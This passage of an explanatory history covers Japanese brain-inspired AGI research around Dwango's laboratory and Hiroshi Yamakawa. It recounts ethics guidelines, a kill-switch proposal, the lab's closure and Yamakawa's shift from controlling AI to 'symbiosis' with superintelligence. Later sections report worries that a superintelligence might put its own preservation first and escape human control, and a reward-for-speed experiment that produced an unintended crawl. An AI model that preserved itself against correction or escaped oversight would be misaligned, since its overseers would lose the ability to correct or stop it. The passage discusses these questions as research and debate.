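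The second claim was the basis for the Initiative's mission of open development, since if many people built AGI together, it would be hard to make it "someone's" project. At a 2015 Tokyo conference reported by Dentsu-ho, he added that AI would affect society so much that AI experts could not think of everything, so an open community with many kinds of expert should develop it.

This addresses the danger that one company or country might control AGI, but not the danger he considered greatest. It could make that danger worse, because publishing a working AGI would give its abilities to anyone with enough computing power. The regulation of possession that Ichisugi proposed would be hard to enforce on software that anyone could copy.

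Yamakawa expected international organisations, governments and companies to control AI together, and some AI systems to monitor others. He also hoped that settling in space would put part of humanity out of any one weapon's reach. None of this explains how to share AGI widely without increasing the number of dangerous actors, and he admitted that a good strategy for complete safety "remains elusive".

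### The ethics guidelines and the meetings of 2017

JSAI had set up an ethics committee in 2014, chaired by Matsuo. Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2016) that almost all the experts in the committee's discussions were sceptical of risks from AI itself, because nobody knew a workable way to build an AI that could improve itself. The paper cited the researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When the Future of Life Institute put the same comparison to Yamakawa, he replied that it was not at all too early to work on safety.

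The committee did not dismiss the subject. Its members noted that experts had misjudged technologies before, and they found some technical research on AI accidents convincing. But they considered the people who used AI a more realistic and immediate danger. Someone might, for instance, use a chatbot to exploit a person's affection and sell them things. In June 2016 the committee published a draft code of ten articles, all about researchers' conduct.

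The final version, JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017), has nine articles. Members must keep AI under control and warn society if they find a potential danger. Under the ninth article, AI itself must follow the same rules as JSAI's members in order to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

In a statement that February, Matsuo (2017) compared the article to Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and wrote that many Japanese people, having grown up with friendly cartoon robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon, could easily imagine AI as part of society. He presented the article as a way to start a discussion about what membership and compliance would mean for a machine. The article gave no method for making an AI obey, and the committee had no immediate plans to check papers or research projects against the guidelines.

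The laboratory did not produce the guidelines. A JSAI presentation lists the committee's nine members in June 2016, and Yamakawa is not among them. Matsuo belonged to both the laboratory and the Initiative, but his main post was elsewhere. Yamakawa's clearest contribution at JSAI was as chief editor of its journal, where he planned a series of articles on the singularity to give the public a calm technical view. The series began in July 2017.

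Yamakawa also took part in a forum that the communications ministry held at the University of Tokyo on 14 and 15 March 2017. The forum had about 200 participants and was meant to promote international discussion of guidelines for AI development. The speakers included Edward Felten, who had worked in the White House science office, and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute. During a panel on risk, speakers agreed that autonomy made an AI both useful and dangerous. Yamakawa suggested a network kill switch as one way to limit the autonomy of AI running in the cloud.

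Matsuo attended the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, which produced 23 principles for beneficial AI. The institute also published them in Japanese. In October, Tokyo hosted a public symposium on AI and society together with a smaller, closed conference on beneficial AI. Arakawa's review of the year mentions that Araya, a Tokyo company headed by the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, was involved in both events, but it does not mention the laboratory.

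### The Miyazaki demonstration

Kawakami's best-known encounter with AI ethics appears in a documentary about Miyazaki and did not concern AGI. Besides running Dwango, Kawakami had worked at Miyazaki's company, Studio Ghibli, as an apprentice to its producer, Toshio Suzuki. The documentary, *Owaranai Hito* (released in English as *Never-Ending Man*), was broadcast by NHK on 13 November 2016 and follows Miyazaki as he tries out computer animation for a short film about a caterpillar. In one scene, Kawakami and a group from Dwango show Miyazaki and his colleagues an experiment.

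On the screen, a distorted human figure drags itself along the ground, using its head like a leg. Kawakami explains that it has learned to move quickly, and that it uses whatever body part works because it feels no pain and does not know that its head is important. This fits reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on speed, it does not favor protecting the body or moving like a person. He says that the movement is creepy and might suit a zombie game, and that AI could produce grotesque movements beyond human imagination.

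Miyazaki replies by talking about a friend with a disability, whose muscles are so stiff that even a high five is difficult. Thinking of him, Miyazaki cannot find the animation interesting. He says that the people who made it have given no thought to pain, that he would never want to use it in his work, and that he feels it is "an insult to life itself". Kawakami answers that it is only an experiment and that they do not mean to show it to the public.

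It is safer to call the figure a Dwango experiment that Kawakami presented than to attribute it to the laboratory, as people often do. None of the laboratory's papers described above is about teaching a body to move, and nothing in the scene involves the whole brain architecture approach. Kawakami was optimistic about machine creativity at the time. Matsuo and colleagues quote him as saying on another NHK programme, in July 2016, that people had thought creativity was difficult because they could not explain it, but that it had turned out to be simple.

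The remark reached a much larger audience in March 2025, after OpenAI released an image generator in ChatGPT and users shared many pictures in Studio Ghibli's style on social media. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used one as a profile picture, and the White House posted one of a weeping woman under arrest. Critics responded by circulating the old clip, often as though Miyazaki had been condemning this kind of software.

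The animated figure Miyazaki saw in 2016 learned to crawl by being rewarded for speed, whereas an image generator learns from enormous numbers of existing pictures. He objected to making entertainment out of a body that reminded him of a friend's suffering, and he said nothing about copying artists' work. A Japanese trade group that includes Studio Ghibli raised that complaint in October 2025, when it asked OpenAI to stop training its video generator, Sora 2, on members' works without permission.

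Still, the critics were right about Miyazaki's general attitude. Later in the scene, Suzuki asks the visitors what they are aiming for, and one says they want to build a machine that can draw pictures as humans do. Afterwards Miyazaki remarks that the end of the world feels near and that humans are losing confidence in themselves. This remark is better evidence of his view of machines that make pictures than the widely quoted line.

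## The closure in 2019 and the work that continued

The laboratory closed in March 2019, after about four and a half years. A former staff member wrote later that year that it closed because of a slump at the parent company. Some researchers still listed the laboratory as their affiliation at JSAI's conference in June, probably because they had submitted their work before it closed. The laboratory had housed the Initiative, which moved to an office lent by Garm, a start-up working on AGI and robotics.

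### Dwango's losses

Dwango's main problem was Niconico, which depended on premium members paying 540 yen a month. *KADOKAWA CORPORATION*, an analyst's report (Sato, 2019), put their number at 1.8 million in March 2019, down 270,000 in a year. At that price, the lost members had been worth about 1.75 billion yen a year. Dwango had also launched a location-based mobile game in November 2018, which did so badly that the company soon decided to end it. Its games business lost about 1.1 billion yen. The group had forecast an operating profit of 1 billion yen from web services for the year, but those services lost nearly 2.6 billion.

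In February 2019, the parent company, Kadokawa Dwango, announced that it would make Dwango a subsidiary of its publishing arm. According to Ressler's *Nobuo Kawakami Steps Down as Kadokawa Dwango President*, it also reported an extraordinary loss of about 3.8 billion yen on Dwango. Kawakami resigned as president of the parent company but remained a director. He also left Dwango's board and became an adviser. The laboratory closed in March, and in July the parent company dropped "Dwango" from its name.

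The former employee attributed the closure to the slump, but that does not explain why Dwango gave up the laboratory instead of cutting something else. The group had record revenue that year, and Sato judged its finances sound, so it could probably have kept a small research team. But its policy for Dwango was to concentrate on selected businesses, and the laboratory had never had a profit target. The man who had hired the laboratory's director had also just lost his executive post. These were probably reasons for the closure too, but that is an inference from the timing.

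Dwango continued to work on machine learning after the laboratory closed. A group called Dwango Media Village works on computer vision, graphics, audio and game AI, with projects such as colouring images and converting one voice into another. One project, on artificial life for mobile devices, is similar to the laboratory's Life in Silico. *Attending the International Conference AAAI2020* (2020) describes group members' visit to a large AI conference in New York in February 2020. In 2023, Dwango was offering mahjong players analysis by NAGA, a program that had reached tenth dan on a popular Japanese site. Most of this work was narrow AI with an obvious use in Dwango's business.

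### The brain reference architecture

Yamakawa joined Matsuo's group at the University of Tokyo in the summer of 2019. He worked there on world models, with which a system learns how its surroundings behave independently of any particular task, as he explained in a comment for Shimizu (2019), in *Activity Report for 2019*. He connected the topic with his 1992 thesis on learning correlations between external inputs, and with related work that had led to a paper he wrote with Matsuo.

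He also continued to develop the whole brain architecture approach through the Initiative. By 2017 the laboratory had a map of connections, but no standard way to decide what the module for each region should compute. Yamakawa proposed one in his 2021 paper on the approach. Its central idea is the brain reference architecture, a specification of brain regions, their connections and their supposed functions, based on neuroscience. Few people know both neuroscience and software engineering well, so he wanted neuroscientists to write the specification and programmers to build software from it. In the paper, he thanks Dwango for funding and Kawakami for discussions, which suggests that some of this work began at the laboratory.

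In the method's first step, contributors search papers and brain atlases for anatomical data and record it as a directed graph called the "brain information flow". Each node is a circuit, which can be as large as the whole visual cortex or as small as a group of similar neurons in one place. Each link is a bundle of nerve fibres running from one circuit to another. As a rule, an entry needs support from at least one peer-reviewed article. Yamakawa admitted that the result was a "chimeric" brain, with mainly human data for the neocortex and many findings from rodents and non-human primates for the rest. Nobody had yet published a full count of human neurons by region.

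The designers then choose a brain region, propose an overall function for it, and check that some known mechanism could turn its inputs into its outputs. They divide the function into components in as many ways as they can, matching components to circuits and signals to connections. Finally, they reject any version that contradicts findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or biological development. Yamakawa called the product a "hypothetical component diagram" because nobody can guarantee that the brain works that way. If several diagrams pass, the database keeps them all.

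His example was the basal ganglia, which researchers often compare to a form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic. One part of such a program chooses actions and another estimates how good each situation is. After each action the program calculates an error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where *r* is the reward it has just received, V(s) and V(s′) are its estimates of future reward in the old and new situations, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means that things went better than expected, so the program becomes more likely to repeat the action. In Yamakawa's diagram, one part of the striatum calculates the values of actions, and a region called the substantia nigra pars compacta calculates the error. The dopamine that this region releases corresponds to δ. Neuroscientists had already proposed this match, so the example explains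 the notation but does not test whether the method can find anything new.

Programmers first build the software from components that follow fixed rules. Once the whole system runs, they replace these one by one with learning modules. Modules that learn together can disrupt one another, a problem BriCA's designers had hoped to solve with training curricula. Introducing the learning modules gradually is a practical way to address it.

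The last step is to compare the program with the brain. Yamakawa listed four possible measures of fidelity:

- how well the program's structure matches the anatomical graph;
- how well each component behaves as the diagram specifies;
- how well its activity reproduces features of real neural activity;
- how well the whole system performs.

Developers could also disable a component and see whether the program makes the same kinds of errors as a person with an injury to the corresponding brain region.

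This procedure produces a separate program for each task, which is not yet general intelligence. Yamakawa therefore planned a further stage in which developers would merge components that represented the same brain circuit in different programs. They could keep the more faithful version or design a new one with the strengths of both. If this worked, one shared component would serve many tasks, avoiding the "big switch" AI he had criticised in 2017. This stage was still a plan in 2021. He set four milestones: an anatomical graph of almost the whole brain, component diagrams covering it, integrated software, and a search for AGI by running and testing that software, mainly in a virtual world.

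### The hippocampus and the robot

The hippocampal formation was one of the first brain regions the Initiative studied with the method. Animals use this group of connected structures deep in the brain for navigation and memory. An early study had used the method to propose which part of the formation does path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. In *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) compared the whole formation with simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), a technique robots use to map an unfamiliar place while working out where they are on the map.

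They wanted to write the region's function as a probabilistic generative model, which describes how hidden causes, such as the robot's position, produce what its sensors detect. The robot then reasons backwards from the sensor readings to the causes. Such a model fits a brain badly because its links cannot form loops, while brain circuits contain many. The backward reasoning also sends signals against the direction of the links, but nerve fibres carry signals essentially one way.

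Taniguchi and colleagues handled the loops by treating a signal's return as an input to the next time step, since a signal takes time to travel round a circuit. For the one-way fibres, they used two linked models, one for predicting sensations from causes and one for inferring causes from sensations, and assigned every connection to one or the other. For the neocortex, they followed existing theories in which signals going up the hierarchy are used for inference and signals coming down are used for prediction. Where the neuroscience was uncertain, they chose whatever would work in a robot.

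The resulting design combines information about where things are relative to the animal's body with information about where they are in the outside world. The hippocampus receives both from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The design also contains a queue of recent events, which is how the researchers interpreted phase precession, a shift in when neurons fire relative to the brain's background rhythm as an animal moves.

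The paper is a feasibility study without a new program or simulation. It argues that the design would work because it extends SLAM methods that already work in robots. That is reasonable evidence that the design could navigate, but much weaker evidence that the hippocampus works this way. The paper also leaves open the most important question for the whole approach, which is whether a robot would navigate better with the brain's layout than with an ordinary SLAM program.

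Neuroscientists have since taken up a related idea to explain the brain itself. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) describes building models from region-specific units connected according to human anatomy. One of the tools it recommends gives programmers direct access to the European human brain atlas that Yamakawa had suggested for the neocortex in 2021, including the strengths and delays of connections and the density of cells in each region. The anatomical data for a brain reference architecture has therefore become easier to obtain, although collecting the data was never the hardest part of building one.

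### The Initiative and AI in 2026

The Initiative was still active in 2026, with Yamakawa as its representative. That April he advertised its annual award in Yamakawa (2026), *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, a message to an international mailing list for computational neuroscientists. The prize is 50,000 yen and a certificate, for work towards brain-inspired AGI over the previous five years. The 2025 winners were Meysam Hashemi, who had helped build a "virtual brain twin" that uses an individual patient's connectome, and Aran Nayebi, who uses embodied agents and whole-brain data to reverse-engineer natural intelligence. The Initiative planned to present the new award at its eleventh symposium in the summer or autumn. These are the activities of a small society that encourages other people's research. That role is close to the Initiative's original mission, but far from the community of 10,000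 engineers that Yamakawa wanted in 2016.

By late 2026, the strongest AI systems were general models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had trained at very large scale, not sets of modules matched to brain regions. Yamakawa had wanted to copy the brain's layout mainly because there were too many ways of combining modules to search them all. Developers of large models mostly avoided this search by training one general network on enormous amounts of data and letting any specialised parts form during training. Brain-like designs might still have other advantages, but they have not been the fastest way to build the most capable AI.

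Researchers in Japan are still working on brain-inspired AI. A session at JSAI's June 2026 conference, *Fundamental AI, theory algorithm* (2026), included a proposal for an AGI architecture that joins modules across two hemispheres. CiNet (2026), a neuroscience centre in Osaka, held an international conference in October that covered topics including "whether neuroscience can lead to better AI".

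### From control to coexistence

Yamakawa's own work has increasingly focused on what happens after AI surpasses humans. In December 2019 he suggested on social media that the singularity might mark the limit of a strategy life has always used, in which many independent creatures vary and compete locally. This resembles his 2017 argument about independent actors with ever more powerful weapons. The evolutionary linguist Kazuo Okanoya replied that he had been reaching a similar view. They and another researcher, Hiroshi Nakagawa, arranged a seminar on the subject for March 2020, according to an announcement by the Initiative quoted on the bookmarking site Hatena.

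In March 2023, Araya and the London AI safety company Conjecture held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo. Yamakawa was also discussing the subject in the press, and the list of his appearances in Matsuo Lab's *Publications* shows that his emphasis changed. The title of his September 2023 piece for the Asahi newspaper's website was a question about whether humans could control AI. A year later, his piece in the newspaper was about how to live in symbiosis with superintelligence.

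He had made the change explicit in June 2024. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa (2024) called for a new field that would start from the premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes, and would look for ways to improve people's chances of surviving and living well. He treated the field as a precaution, acknowledging that it might prove unnecessary if superintelligence took more than a century, humanity decided to stop its development, or someone found a way to control it. The first workshop on the subject took place at a major AI conference in Pennsylvania in March 2025.

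It is hard to explain why a superintelligence would want to live alongside humans. In *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (2024), Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto warned that it might put its own preservation ahead of human values. In *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (2024), Yamakawa considered a superintelligence that cared about all sentient beings, whether or not they were useful to it. Human welfare would probably be safe with such a machine. But he also discussed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so high intelligence alone would not make a machine altruistic.

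A year later, in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) introduced a more hopeful possibility, the "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, advanced AI might arrive at benevolent values under certain conditions. He contrasted it with the better-known worry that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves, and might therefore escape human control.

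On 13 June 2025 he published an "Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto", which argues that humanity's most promising future is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to flourish together and protect one another from catastrophe. By then he sounded more certain about the future. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he said at a meeting on the manifesto that superintelligence was unavoidable and that AI's part in developing AI was speeding its arrival. A second meeting that July discussed building an ["AI immune system"]. An opinion column, NDTV's *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*, teased him for the manifesto's sentiment but thought he had touched on a sensitive subject.

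On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, one reader of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving the alignment or control problem first, or it would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto implied spending more on that problem, did not promise equality, and was also about what people could do if control failed. The reply corrects a misreading, but much of the objection still holds. Giving a superintelligence a lasting concern for people would solve a large part of alignment. If developers cannot do that, people have to hope that it develops such a concern by itself, and the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis does not yet give much reason to expect that.

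Yamakawa's later work is partly an attempt to study how this could happen. *Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa and Endo, 2025), written with Rafal Rzepka and Ryutaro Ichise, contrasts a "control paradigm", which tries to keep AI under human control, with a "symbiosis paradigm", which aims for an egalitarian relationship. It proposes research on ethical norms that different intelligences might form on their own and that would help them live together. On 1 January 2026 Yamakawa became chair of a new Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter within the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese organisation. In his greeting for its launch (2026), he wrote that humanity's ability to use and control AI as a mere tool was changing, and that preparing for symbiosis was crucial to human survival.

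In 2017 Yamakawa thought the greatest danger was the growing number of people, and perhaps machines, able to destroy everyone, and he expected governments, companies and international organisations to control AI together. He now plans for the possibility that nobody will control it. He had also hoped that a brain-like design would help AI share human values, whereas symbiosis is meant to include many kinds of intelligence. He still sympathises with intelligence in any form, but the manifesto does not accept the "abandoning humanity" that he contemplated in 2017. It includes human survival in the terms of symbiosis, but does not yet explain what would make a superintelligence keep to them.
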